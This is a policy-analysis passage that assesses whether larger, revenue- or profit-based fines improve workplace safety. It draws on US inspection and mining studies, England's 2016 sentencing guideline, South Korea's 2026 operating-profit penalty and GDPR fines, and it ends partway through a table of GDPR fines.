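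The evidence for publicity is stronger than the evidence for executive liability. Johnson found fewer violations and injuries, and could separate the effect of publicity from that of the fine. The Korean Act combined prison terms, company fines, larger damages and publication, so even a clear fall in deaths would not have shown which measure worked. The Korean government names workplaces only after a final conviction, often years after the accident, while OSHA sent its press releases when it issued the penalties.

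But publicity may work less well elsewhere. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) warns that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken its effect. A refinery may have no other refinery within 5 kilometres to learn from a press release about its violations. Workers could respond because they faced the hazards themselves, but people near Parkersburg who drank water containing C8 could not put pressure on DuPont by asking for higher wages. Customers sometimes apply pressure instead, as when BP's fuel sales and margins fell in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, but few people choose a car based on who made its steel.

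Personal liability might deter more, even with much smaller penalties, if the law punished managers for hazards such as an unguarded press before anyone was hurt. The Korean Act applies only after someone has died or several people have become seriously injured or ill, which is rare at any one company. Inspectors would have many more chances to enforce a law against the hazard itself. Such a law would probably work best at companies like Horn Packaging, where the chief executive himself ordered the machine back into use, so nobody would have to work out who had made the decision.

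## Whether companies respond to the size of a fine

Revenue-based penalties and the harm rule both rely on the size of the fine, *F*, but much of the research on enforcement doesn't test whether size matters. It answers one of two other questions, and people often run the three together:

- Does an inspection make a workplace safer?
- Does an inspection that ends in a penalty do more than one that doesn't?
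- Does a large penalty do more than a small one?

Only the last question concerns the size of the fine. Suppose an inspector tells the owner of the press factory that its guards are missing, and the owner fits them the next day. He may not have noticed the danger, he may fear a second visit, or a fine of any size may be enough to worry him. In each case, a $500,000 penalty and a $1.5 million penalty would have the same result, so tying the penalty to revenue would gain nothing.

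### Inspections

The best-known test comes from California, where the state agency Cal/OSHA randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that Cal/OSHA had not selected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that inspections cut injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined.

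Random selection matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint. Injury rates tend to fall after a bad year anyway, so in an ordinary comparison, some of that fall would look like an effect of the inspection. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make employers keep fuller injury logs, which can make a safer factory look more dangerous.

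The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names and had to find comparison firms themselves, matching on industry, region and size. For this reason the Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. None of the OSHA enforcement studies in the review received the top rating. The California firms were also much smaller than US Steel, with only one site each and an average of 34 employees.

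A later study used the lottery by which federal OSHA chose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. It covered 13,251 establishments between 2001 and 2010, and this time the researchers knew which ones had not been selected. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports that selection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 per cent over four years. Among workplaces that were inspected, the reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if the estimate is right, the agency spent around $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

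*Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses evidence in health care, concluded more cautiously that inspections reduce injuries in the long term by an uncertain amount. Of the 23 studies it covered, some found that injuries fell after inspections and others found that they stayed level. The reviewers judged the quality of the evidence low to very low. The later federal trial supports the same conclusion.

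Inspections probably help, but the reason is unclear. Levine estimated that an inspection in California saved an employer and its insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 in injury costs over five years, before subtracting the cost of any repairs. The range depends on a rough survey of how much injuries cost employers indirectly. If the savings were even half that large, some employers had been overlooking precautions that would have paid for themselves, and an inspection can correct that mistake whatever the size of the fine.

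### Inspections with and without a penalty

*A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. For the review, researchers at the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, examined 43 studies from 1990 to 2013, selected from 11,947 references.

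The Institute for Work & Health's press release, *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*, reports strong evidence that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries, but the institute called that evidence moderate in an earlier article. In a 2007 review of older research, it found weaker evidence, "limited to mixed", that the threat of inspections and penalties alone reduces injuries.

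These reviews use "strong" to describe how consistent the findings are, not how large the effect is. In the 2007 review, it meant that at least three high-quality studies agreed. A small but reliable improvement would therefore get the same label as a large one.

The comparison also has a flaw that agreement among studies cannot fix, because inspectors penalise the workplaces where they find violations. For example, one factory might have ten injuries a year, three of them from unguarded presses, while another has guards and seven injuries. An inspector fines the first and orders it to fit guards, and its injuries fall to seven. The inspector finds no violations at the second, where injuries stay at seven. A researcher would see a 30 per cent improvement after the inspection with a penalty and none after the inspection without one, even if the order to fit guards caused the whole improvement.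 To isolate the effect of the fine, inspectors would have to waive it at random among workplaces with the same violations.

The Cochrane reviewers, who set stricter conditions, concluded that the effect of fines is uncertain. They found some signs that penalties help at small firms in the short term, but not in the medium term.

The institute's president, Cam Mustard, overstated the 2016 result when he took it as further proof that specific deterrence works much better than general deterrence. An employer whom an inspector visits but does not penalize is in a different position from one who only fears a visit, and Johnson found that employers responded strongly to newspaper reports of a nearby employer's penalty.

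Environmental enforcement offers more support for general deterrence. In a 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, the economists Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional fine reduced the violation rate across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from other mills, which had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

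That large response suggests that a fine can have an effect that an inspector's letter can't. But Shimshack and Ward compared a fine with no fine, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of a fine's size. A mill that learns its regulator has started imposing fines may raise its estimate of *p*, the chance of paying, without giving much thought to *F*. States also decide when to impose fines, and a state that starts may be getting stricter in other ways at the same time.

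### Higher fines at American mines

The closest thing to a test of whether the size of a fine matters comes from mining. In 2006 Congress ordered the government to revise its penalties for mine safety violations, and the new scale took effect in April 2007. Average penalties more than tripled. In an example that officials published with the rule, the average fine at one coal mine would have risen from $68 to $586. Then in October 2007 the Mine Safety and Health Administration promised to carry out every inspection the law requires, which it had been failing to do. The law requires four inspections a year at an underground mine and two at a surface mine.

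In *Regulation Enforcement*, Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022) used the gap between these two changes to separate the effect of higher fines from the effect of more inspections. They followed about 7,500 mines from 2004 to 2009, counting a mine again if its operator changed, and grouped them by whether the local inspection office had increased its visits. The table gives the average number of accidents per mine in each quarter.

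| Mines | Old fines, to March 2007 | Higher fines, April to December 2007 | Higher fines, 2008 and 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, inspections rose more | 0.367 | 0.348 | 0.318 |
| Surface, inspections rose less or not at all | 0.252 | 0.235 | 0.220 |
| Underground, inspections rose more | 2.611 | 2.729 | 2.492 |
| Underground, inspections rose less or not at all | 1.745 | 1.652 | 1.455 |

Gmeiner and Gmeiner detected no response to the higher fines. After the inspection drive began, accidents started to fall at the mines whose local office had increased its visits. The researchers estimate that by the end of 2009 these mines had about 42 per cent fewer accidents on the surface and 22 per cent fewer underground than they would otherwise have had. Inspections had risen by 41 per cent on the surface and 11 per cent underground.

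Those reductions look much bigger than anything in the table. Between the last two columns, accidents fell by 9 per cent at underground mines that got more inspections and by 12 per cent at those that didn't. Gmeiner and Gmeiner reply that the mines without more inspections had been improving steadily for years, while the others had not improved until inspections increased. Their estimates depend on assuming that both earlier trends would have continued, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

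The study would not detect a response to the new fines that took a year, because only three quarters separate the two changes. Its estimate of the fines' effect is also imprecise. At surface mines in the first row, the immediate change after April 2007 was close to zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 17 per cent to a rise of about 20 per cent. The study might well have missed a reduction in injuries as large as the one inspections achieved in California.

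The inspections may also have worked partly because the fines were higher. Suppose the chance of a penalty was 20 per cent and the fine was $100, so the expected penalty was $20. Tripling the fine raises that to $60. A 40 per cent increase in inspections then raises the chance to 28 per cent and the expected penalty to $84, a gain of $24. At the old fine, the same increase in inspections would have added only $8. Gmeiner and Gmeiner accept that they measured the effect of more inspections only at the higher fines.

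But by the same calculation, tripling the fine added $40 to the expected penalty, more than the $24 from the inspections, so under Becker's model it should have had the larger effect. It had no visible effect, which is some evidence that mine operators paid little attention to amounts of this size. Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that the fines may still have been too small, or that operators treated them as the price of breaking the rules. They cite a 2000 paper by Gneezy and Rustichini, who found that parents at Israeli day-care centres came late more often after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness.

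Li (2020), whose results Gmeiner and Gmeiner describe, reached a different conclusion about the same increase, finding that safety at coal mines did improve. Li looked at flagrant violations, meaning reckless or repeated failures to deal with a known danger, for which fines can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. These violations are very rare, and only about 8 per cent of Li's observations came from mines that had ever had one. Both findings can be right if operators ignored a rise from $68 to $586 but responded to a possible six-figure fine. Supporters of revenue-based penalties would expect that, but one study of an unusual group of mines is weak evidence for it.

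### The 78 per cent increase of 2016

On 1 August 2016, OSHA raised its maximum penalties by 78 per cent. The maximum rose from $7,000 to $12,471 for a serious violation and from $70,000 to $124,709 for a wilful or repeated one, according to *OSHA Announces Massive Penalty Increases (and for other Agencies)* (2016), a note to employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips. The increase was sudden and unrelated to any one company's safety record, which makes it well suited to a causal study of how higher penalties affect injuries, but nobody appears to have published one.

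The injury data are hard to interpret because the reporting rules had just changed. Since 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA whenever an accident puts a single worker in hospital, rather than only when it puts three or more there. They must also report every amputation and every loss of an eye. Business Insurance's *OSHA fines spike on penalty overhaul* (2017) gives 10,395 reports of severe injuries in 2015 and 10,887 in 2016, the year fines went up. This increase of nearly 5 per cent is at least as likely to mean that more employers had heard of the rule as that more workers were severely injured.

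The other difficulty is finding workplaces that the increase did not affect. Some may be in states that delayed adopting it. Twenty-two states run their own safety agencies for private employers, and several argued that they did not have to match the new maximums (Haynes Boone, *Penalties for State OSHA Programs May Increase*, 2017). OSHA told them in January 2017 that their penalties had to be at least as effective as its own. A researcher could compare injuries in states that delayed with those in states where federal OSHA applied the new maximums at once.

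Even a flawless study of this kind would provide little evidence about how large companies respond to fines based on revenue, which can be much larger. The 2016 increase for one serious violation was $5,471, or about $1,600 for an employer that qualified for a 70 per cent size reduction. A fine of 1 per cent of revenue for a company like US Steel would be about $158 million. If employers ignored the 2016 increase, a supporter of revenue-based penalties could fairly say it was far too small to matter to a large company.

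### Comparing companies that paid more with companies that paid less

When there is no change in the law to study, researchers can compare companies that received different fines. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, matched about 3,600 American plants that OSHA fined at their first planned inspection with 3,600 similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. The inspections took place between 2000 and 2015. Watson counted a plant as highly fined if its fine was more than $100 per worker, which is $5,000 for a plant with 50 workers.

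The outcomes are jobs, closures and pay. In the year-by-year estimates, employment rose by up to 5 per cent after a low fine and fell by a similar amount just after a high one, and both effects faded within a few years. Averaged over all the years after the inspection, the differences are small and mostly within the range of chance:

| Outcome, compared with similar unfined plants | Low fine | High fine |
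|---|---|---|
| Employment | +1.7% | −0.9% |
| Chance of a difference at least this large if fines had no effect | 15% | 63% |
| Yearly risk of closing, in percentage points | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Chance of a difference at least this large if fines had no effect | 7% | 16% |

About 1 per cent of plants close in an ordinary year, so a change of half a percentage point raises or lowers the closure rate by about half. Watson's explanation is that managers do not know which repairs would pay for themselves. OSHA tends to set low fines for hazards that are cheap to fix, and having to fix them can leave the plant better off. This fits Levine's estimate of what inspections save employers in California.

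The table doesn't isolate the effect of a larger fine, because the highly fined plants had different hazards. The average fine per worker was $50 for violations involving portable fire extinguishers and $2,700 for those involving machine guards and training. Rebuilding presses also costs a plant much more than buying extinguishers, regardless of the fine. A fine of a little over $5,000 would rarely close a plant with 50 workers by itself. Watson also found that highly fined plants paid new recruits 4.4 per cent more, which suggests that their reputation among workers had suffered. Johnson thought the same pressure lay behind the response to press releases. The study doesn't show whether anyone was less likely to get hurt.

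*Safety regulation enforcement and production safety* (Fan, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant to the question, and its sample consists of companies large enough to be listed on the stock market. The study followed 2,965 American manufacturers from 2000 to 2014, of which 694 had at least one violation. Each past violation was associated with 7 per cent fewer repeats of the same violation and 3 per cent more violations of other rules. Companies seem to have corrected the violations that inspectors recorded but not other safety problems.

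Past violations predicted further violations less strongly among companies that had received higher fines. The link was about half as strong when a company's average fine was one standard deviation above the mean. Fan and colleagues conclude that stringent penalties make enforcement more effective. Among companies with a certified safety management system, past violations did not predict further violations.

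These are correlations, even though Fan and colleagues controlled for company size, profits, the number of inspections and the share of violations that were wilful or repeated. OSHA sets a fine by how dangerous the violation is, so a company with high past fines has probably had a more frightening experience than one with low fines, perhaps including a death, and might have improved even without the fine. The study also measures the number of violations that inspectors found, not injuries. A company can reduce that number by removing hazards or by getting better at passing inspections.

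### What managers know about other companies' fines

The size of a fine can deter other companies only if their managers have at least a rough idea of the amount. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) tested this for environmental penalties in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. They picked eight serious cases that the Environmental Protection Agency had publicised in 2000, including a $9 million penalty against a steel company and a 12-month sentence for an executive at a metal-plating firm. They then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas.

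Only 42 per cent of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, though 89 per cent could recall a fine against some other company. When the interviewers described the case and asked what the fine might be, 68 per cent of those who offered a figure guessed too low by a factor of about ten. Even among respondents who had heard of the case, 59 per cent guessed too low.

About 63 per cent of the managers said they had acted in response to a penalty elsewhere, usually by reviewing their procedures, though 32 per cent had installed new equipment. Managers who could describe particular cases were more likely to have acted, but those who expected a larger fine or thought detection more likely were not. Thornton and colleagues think most of these companies already meant to comply, and that hearing of a penalty elsewhere reminds them to check their routines and reassures them that competitors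 who cheat get caught.

This is evidence against any theory in which companies weigh the expected fine (*p* × *F*) against their savings, but it does not make the size of the fine irrelevant. Respondents tended to remember dramatic cases. Of those who could give an amount for the fine they had in mind, 43 per cent named a case of $1 million or more. If managers act on the cases they remember, and remember the ones with huge fines, an occasional very large fine could deter more than a general increase in small ones. Fines set as a percentage of revenue would certainly be large for big companies.

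The survey can't confirm that. Interviewers asked people at the end of an interview about penalties whether penalties had ever made them do anything, which encourages them to say yes, and nobody checked the answers. About 70 per cent of the facilities had fewer than 100 employees, and a multinational with its own lawyers may know the usual size of fines much better than a small plating works does.

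### A study that would settle it

No good study isolates the effect of a fine's size on workplace safety. The mining study comes closest, but it covers nine months and modest sums, and a second policy began before the first had much time to work.

A convincing test would vary only *F*. An agency would divide companies at random into two groups, inspect both equally often and give both the same publicity. It would tell one group in advance that the present penalties apply, and the other that a serious violation will cost, say, 1 per cent of revenue. Researchers would then count injuries for at least five years, using workers' compensation claims or hospital records. They would include sites that no inspector visited, because the threat of a fine is meant to deter violations there too. They would also need to record how often violations ended in a penalty. Companies have more reason to contest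 a large fine, and inspectors may be more reluctant to propose one, so raising *F* could lower *p*.

The test would have to be large, perhaps tens of thousands of workplaces, because the extra effect of a larger fine is probably smaller than the effect of the whole inspection. Researchers in California detected a 9 per cent fall in injuries with 818 firms, but 13,251 establishments were not quite enough to confirm a fall of 3 or 4 per cent. Courts would probably also object to using a lottery to fine two companies differently for the same offence. A government that had already decided to adopt revenue-based penalties could avoid this objection by introducing them region by region in random order.

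OSHA's existing rules allow a cheaper, small-scale test. OSHA reduces fines for smaller employers, so a $16,550 fine falls to $4,965 for an employer with 25 workers and to $11,585 for one with 26. If the size of a fine affects safety, injury rates should be slightly lower just above the cutoff. Researchers would have to check that employers don't stop hiring at 25 to stay below it, and that no other rule changes at the same size. The result would apply only to small employers and to a difference of $6,620.

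An agency could also experiment with changing what managers believe, which needs no change in the law. It might randomly assign employers to receive a letter about how often it inspects, a letter about the largest fines it has imposed in their industry, or an ordinary safety leaflet. Since most managers in the environmental survey guessed a tenth of the true fine or less, a letter with the real figure would raise the fine they expect far more than the 2016 increase did.

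## What happened where fines were tied to revenue or profit

Most studies of enforcement cannot separate the effect of a fine's size from the effects of the inspection, publicity and violation that came with it. When a government ties fines to company size, fines rise much more for large companies than for small ones, while inspections can stay the same, so researchers can compare the two groups. England and Wales made such a change for safety offences in 2016. The European Union has set percentage maximums for data protection fines since 2018, and South Korea's National Assembly approved its penalty on operating profit in October 2026.

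### How an English judge reaches a fine

The Sentencing Council's guideline has applied since 1 February 2016. In England and Wales, exposing people to a risk is itself a safety offence, so a court can convict a company even if nobody was hurt. The judge first decides how culpable the company was. Culpability is very high if the company broke the law deliberately, and high if it ignored its workers' warnings or left a danger in place for a long time. It is medium if the company had safety systems but did not follow them properly, and low if its failings were minor and isolated.

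The judge then assigns the offence to one of four harm categories, based on how serious an injury it could have caused and how likely that injury was. A high chance of death is category 1, and a low chance of a minor injury is category 4. If the offence endangered several people or was a significant cause of an actual injury, the judge must consider a higher category or a higher fine within the same category.

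The court considers revenue only after assessing culpability and harm. Suppose the owner of the press factory ignored workers who complained about the missing guards, and it was highly likely that someone would crush a hand and be unable to go back to work. Culpability is high and the harm is in category 2. The starting fine is £54,000 for a company with revenue of up to £2 million, £100,000 for £2 million to £10 million, £450,000 for £10 million to £50 million, and £1.1 million above that.

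From there, the judge raises the fine for factors such as previous convictions and lowers it for factors such as a good safety record. The judge also checks the result against the company's profits and other finances, and considers whether the fine would hurt employees or customers. A guilty plea can then reduce the fine by up to a third.

The Sentencing Council analysed judges' remarks in 53 cases against organisations and found that judges cited reasons to lower the fine (mitigating factors) in 94 per cent of them and reasons to raise it (aggravating factors) in 28 per cent. It chose about half of the cases because the fines were £500,000 or more, so other cases may differ.

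### Bands are not percentages

The table gives the starting fine for the gravest offences as a share of revenue at each end of a band.

| Company's revenue | Starting fine | Share at bottom of band | Share at top of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £250,000 | No lower limit | 12.5% |
| £2 million to £10 million | £450,000 | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| £10 million to £50 million | £1.6 million | 16% | 3.2% |
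| £50 million or more | £4 million | 8% | No upper limit |

Within a band, the starting fine is a smaller share of revenue for larger companies, but that share jumps at the next threshold. If a builder's revenue grows by 4 per cent, from £49 million to £51 million, its starting fine rises from £1.6 million to £4 million.

The ranges for fines stop rising once a company's revenue passes £50 million, so above that point fines keep falling as a share of revenue. For the gravest offences by large companies, the ordinary range ends at £10 million, according to the British Safety Council's *£6.5m fine for child's railway death*. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of £50 million, but 0.1 per cent for a company with sales of £10 billion.

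Officials knew about this effect. In a July 2015 paper for the Sentencing Council, they calculated large companies' fines as a share of £100 million in revenue and noted that the share would be smaller for companies with higher sales. Some respondents to the Council's consultation asked for extra bands above £50 million, and others asked for a multiplier to scale up fines for very large companies.

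The Sentencing Council refused both. It had recently raised the threshold for a large company from £25.9 million to £50 million in its guideline on environmental offences, and wanted the two guidelines to match. In a case against the water company Thames Water, the Court of Appeal had also just warned judges against "mechanistic extrapolation" from the fines for large companies. The Council therefore left judges to decide how much more a very large company should pay.

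### The 2025 change for very large companies

Under the sentencing guideline's original wording, where a company's revenue "very greatly exceeds" £50 million, it "may be necessary" for the judge to go outside the range for large companies. The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2024* (2024) reports that the Environment Agency, which prosecutes polluters, complained that this was too little guidance. It pointed out that a £5 million fine affects a company with revenue of £200 million far more than one with £4 billion. The fine is 2.5 per cent of revenue for the smaller company and 0.125 per cent for the larger.

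The Sentencing Council (2025) changed the wording, effective 1 June 2025, so that judges now "should consider" fines outside the range for large companies. There is still no revenue threshold for a very large company and no formula for its fine.

The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments* describes conflicting responses to the consultation. The Environment Agency thought it almost inconceivable that the ranges for large companies could suit a very large one. The Health and Safety Lawyers' Association wanted judges to start from those ranges and consider increases for aggravating factors instead of size alone. It also complained that judges often fail to make the adjustments the guideline allows for a company's finances. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland asked solicitors and barristers about their experience and found that courts differ considerably over which companies they treat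 as very large, but the new wording doesn't resolve those differences.

Lawyers also disagree about how much has changed. Pump Court's *Big fines may be getting bigger* (2025) predicts major consequences for large businesses. One reason to expect higher fines, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Very large organisations’ face higher fines under Sentencing Council guidance*, is that judges will now consider proportionality when they choose a starting point as well as when they review the result. Gowling WLG's *Very large organisations sentencing guidelines evolution not revolution* describes the change as incremental.

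Earlier cases give Gowling some support. In a case reported in 2017, the Court of Appeal had already treated Tata Steel UK, with revenue of about £4 billion, as very large and considered a fine outside the range. But neither that case nor the new wording comes close to making fines a fixed percentage of revenue. For the gravest offences, a company with revenue of £50 million faces a starting fine of 8 per cent of that revenue. For Tata, 8 per cent would be £320 million, far more than any English court has imposed for a safety offence.

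### Fines rose most for large companies

In 2019 the Sentencing Council published an assessment of the guideline's first months. It compared fines imposed from January to October 2015 with those from February to November 2016, leaving out the three months in between because judges might already have been using the new guideline. The median fine for an organisation rose from £12,000 to £60,000 and the average from £40,500 to £221,700.

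To break the results down by company size, the Council used cases from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, and looked up the companies' revenue in their published accounts. The comparison covers 161 cases from the 16 months to October 2015 and 129 from the 16 months after the guideline took effect.

| Company's revenue | Median fine before | Median fine after | Increase |
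|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £10 million | £20,100 | £45,200 | 2.2 times |
| £10 million to £50 million | £20,000 | £100,000 | 5 times |
| £50 million or more | £25,000 | £370,800 | 15 times |

The 2016 guideline made fines rise with company size, but not in proportion to it. Before 2016, a large company typically paid only about £5,000 more than a small one. Afterwards, a large company typically paid £370,800, about eight times the £45,200 that a small one paid. A fine of £370,800 is 0.7 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of £50 million and 0.04 per cent for one with sales of £1 billion, while £45,200 is 2.3 per cent for a company with sales of £2 million.

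The Council warned that judges might have been dealing with more serious offences after February 2016, which would have raised fines anyway. Magistrates' courts, which handle less serious cases, had also gained the power to impose unlimited fines in March 2015. Before that their limit was £20,000, and some of the earlier cases date from that period. This change probably had a small effect, because the Crown Court hears the most serious cases and had always been able to impose unlimited fines.

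Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between large and small companies. Fines for small companies doubled, though the Council had not expected them to rise. If whatever caused that had also doubled large companies' fines, their median would have reached about £56,000, but it reached almost seven times that. The later period had only 129 cases, so the true multiple could be quite different, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

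Even the highest fines were small for the companies that paid them. The British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines significantly increase for health and safety* cites HSE data showing 38 fines above £500,000 after the guideline was introduced. The largest was £5 million, which the theme park operator Merlin paid in 2016. That was roughly 0.4 per cent of Merlin's group revenue the year before, which was about £1.3 billion.

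Tying fines to revenue does not guarantee that they will be large. For food safety offences, courts use the same revenue bands but lower starting fines, and the median fine rose only from £1,500 to £2,500.

### Injuries before and after

The assessment measured fines but not safety, so the injury figures come from HSE's annual statistics, which run from April to March. The table uses the original figures, some of which HSE later revised slightly. Employers must report certain serious injuries, such as amputations and most fractures, and any injury that keeps someone from their normal work for more than seven days.

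| Year to March | Workers killed | Other injuries reported by employers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 142 | 76,000 |
| 2016 | 144 | 72,700 |
| 2017 | 137 | 70,100 |
| 2018 | 144 | 71,100 |
| 2019 | 147 | 69,200 |

Deaths hardly changed, at roughly 0.45 a year per 100,000 workers. Reported injuries fell by about 5 per cent in the three years after March 2016, but they had fallen by more than 4 per cent in the single year before. These figures show no sign that the jump in fines made British workplaces much safer.

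The figures don't show that the guideline failed, either. Employment grew over these years, and changes in the number of inspections, the mix of industries or the honesty of reporting could have hidden an improvement or made one appear where there was none. The figures include Scotland, where the guideline does not apply. They also include the self-employed and workers at small companies, where fines rose least.

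There are too few deaths each year for a modest effect to be visible in the national total. If 144 deaths are expected in a year, the actual count will differ from that by more than twelve in about one year in three by chance alone. A guideline that prevented 5 per cent of deaths would save about seven lives a year, which is well within that variation.

Comparing companies of different sizes would be more informative. Fines rose about fifteenfold for companies with revenue above £50 million and roughly doubled for those below £10 million. If the size of a fine matters, injury rates should have fallen faster at the large companies after 2016 than at the small ones. Researchers would need to check that injury rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2016, since large companies may have been improving faster for years.

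### A test at the £50 million threshold

The bands allow a sharper test. A company with revenue of £49 million and one with £51 million are nearly the same size and probably have similar hazards, but the starting fine is about two and a half times as high for the larger one in almost every category of offence. If larger fines deter, injury rates should be lower just above £50 million than just below it. Johnson used this method to study OSHA's press releases, with the penalty amount in place of revenue.

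The data exist, since companies of this size publish accounts and HSE holds the injury reports. No published study seems to have combined them for this purpose. Researchers would face several difficulties:

- Companies might hold down their reported sales to stay below the threshold. An unusually large number of companies just under £50 million would be a warning sign.
- Judges can adjust a fine after looking at the company's finances, which might smooth out the jump. Researchers should first check that actual fines rise at the threshold.
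- Revenue changes from year to year, and courts normally ask for three years of accounts, so managers of a company near the line may not know which band would apply.

The test would also need a lot of data. Suppose 1,000 companies have revenue within £5 million of the threshold, half of them on each side, and each employs 250 people. If three in every thousand workers suffer a reportable injury each year, each side would have 375 injuries a year. The two totals would have to differ by about 14 per cent for researchers to rule out chance with the usual confidence. With five years of data, a difference of about 6 per cent would be enough. Random inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent, and researchers would need several years of data to detect an effect of that size.

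Even clear evidence of no effect would not settle whether revenue-based fines can deter violations. Suppose one company in a thousand is fined for the most serious kind of offence each year. Crossing the threshold raises the starting fine by £2.4 million, but it raises the expected penalty by only £2,400 a year, which is trivial for a company with sales of £50 million. Managers who ignored that increase might still respond to a much larger fine, or to the same fine if prosecutions were more frequent.

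The other two thresholds would provide a useful check, because the starting fine for the gravest offences rises by a factor of 3.6 at £10 million and 1.8 at £2 million. If fines deter, the fall in injuries per worker across the threshold should be largest at £10 million. Many more companies have revenue near £2 million, but each has few employees, so most would report no injuries in a given year.

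### South Korea's penalty on operating profit

South Korea's Assembly voted 161 to 52, with six abstentions, to approve a new penalty of up to 5 per cent of operating profit after three deaths in a year.

The labour ministry had also considered a maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue, but the final bill left it out (최, 2026, *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*). Both main parties accepted the 5 per cent figure, but the opposition People Power Party wanted to limit fines to 5 billion won, while the ruling Democratic Party wanted no fixed limit. That limit would have removed the link to profit for every company with profits above 100 billion won. Hyundai's estimated maximum fine would have fallen from 330 billion won to 5 billion.

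The final law keeps the separate ceiling of 3 billion won for companies with little or no profit. Korean newspapers differ on when this ceiling applies. 최 writes that it applies whenever the calculated penalty would be below 3 billion won, which covers every company with an operating profit below 60 billion won. 세계일보 reports that it applies only when the profit itself is below 3 billion won.

The difference matters for companies such as the manufacturer Anjeon Gongeop, where a factory fire killed 14 people in March 2026. Using each company's latest published accounts, the table applies the law to Anjeon Gongeop and to the battery maker Aricell, where a fire killed 23 workers in 2024. Both fires happened before the law passed, so the figures are only illustrations.

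| | Aricell, 2024 | Anjeon Gongeop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.6 billion won | 135.8 billion won |
| Operating profit | −4.2 billion won | 16.4 billion won |
| 5% of operating profit | Nothing | 820 million won |
| 3% of revenue, the dropped option | 78 million won | 4.1 billion won |
| Maximum as 최 describes the law | 3 billion won | 3 billion won |
| Maximum as 세계일보 describes the law | 3 billion won | 820 million won |

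Under the first reading, Anjeon Gongeop could owe 18 per cent of its operating profit, and under the second only 5 per cent. The second reading is odd because a company with a profit of 2.9 billion won could owe up to 3 billion, while one with a profit of 3.1 billion could owe no more than 155 million. The first reading has no such drop, because 5 per cent of 60 billion won is exactly 3 billion. The first reading is therefore more plausible, but the answer depends on the text of the law and its implementing decree.

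Aricell's maximum penalty is the same under both readings and exceeds its revenue for the year. Because the company made a loss, a penalty based on profit alone would have been zero, even though 23 people died. The separate ceiling allows a penalty in such cases. But it also makes the penalty a flat sum for loss-making companies, which supporters of size-based penalties wanted to avoid, and Aricell might not have been able to pay it. The dropped option of 3 per cent of revenue would have been affordable at 78 million won, but that is only about 3.4 million won per death.

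### Objections from employers and unions

The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, warned in a statement quoted by 세계일보 that large workplaces could face astronomical penalties and that smaller companies might not survive. The Aricell figures support the warning about small companies, although the ministry does not have to charge the maximum. The opposition lawmaker Kim Wi-sang argued in the Assembly that bankrupting companies and taking away jobs would not protect workers' lives (김, 2026, *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'*).

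Lee Yong-woo of the ruling party replied that very few companies lose three workers in a year through their own violations. The Federation of Korean Trade Unions welcomed the law but saw this as a weakness, because a penalty that so few employers would face may prevent little. It also fears that the decree will allow generous reductions.

Official records support the view that the law will seldom apply. 최 examined a ministry list of workplaces where safety violations became final in 2025, for accidents in earlier years. Only one, belonging to the builder SGC eTEC, had three or more deaths between 2019 and 2023. The list may understate the number of companies at risk, since a large employer could have three deaths spread across several sites. It also leaves out any case still in the courts.

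Nobody can yet say whether the penalty works. It takes effect six months after promulgation, in April 2027 at the earliest, and when the Assembly voted, the government had not settled the decree that will govern how the ministry calculates some penalties. Even later, its effect on deaths will be hard to isolate, because the same law also lets subcontracted workers demand that the main contractor stop dangerous work, provides rewards for people who report violations, and allows the ministry to seek the cancellation of a company's business registration after repeated fatal accidents.

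### Europe's 4 per cent maximum for data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. For the most serious violations, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For companies with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is therefore a fixed sum, as it is for loss-making companies in South Korea. A company with annual revenue of €5 million could in theory be fined four times that amount.

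The table shows how far some well-known fines fell below 4 per cent of group revenue for the year before the fine. It uses rounded, commonly reported figures.

| Company | Regulator and year | Fine | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | France, 2019 | €50 million | $137 billion | 0.04% |
| British Airways | Britain, 2020 | £20 million | £13 billion | 0.15% |
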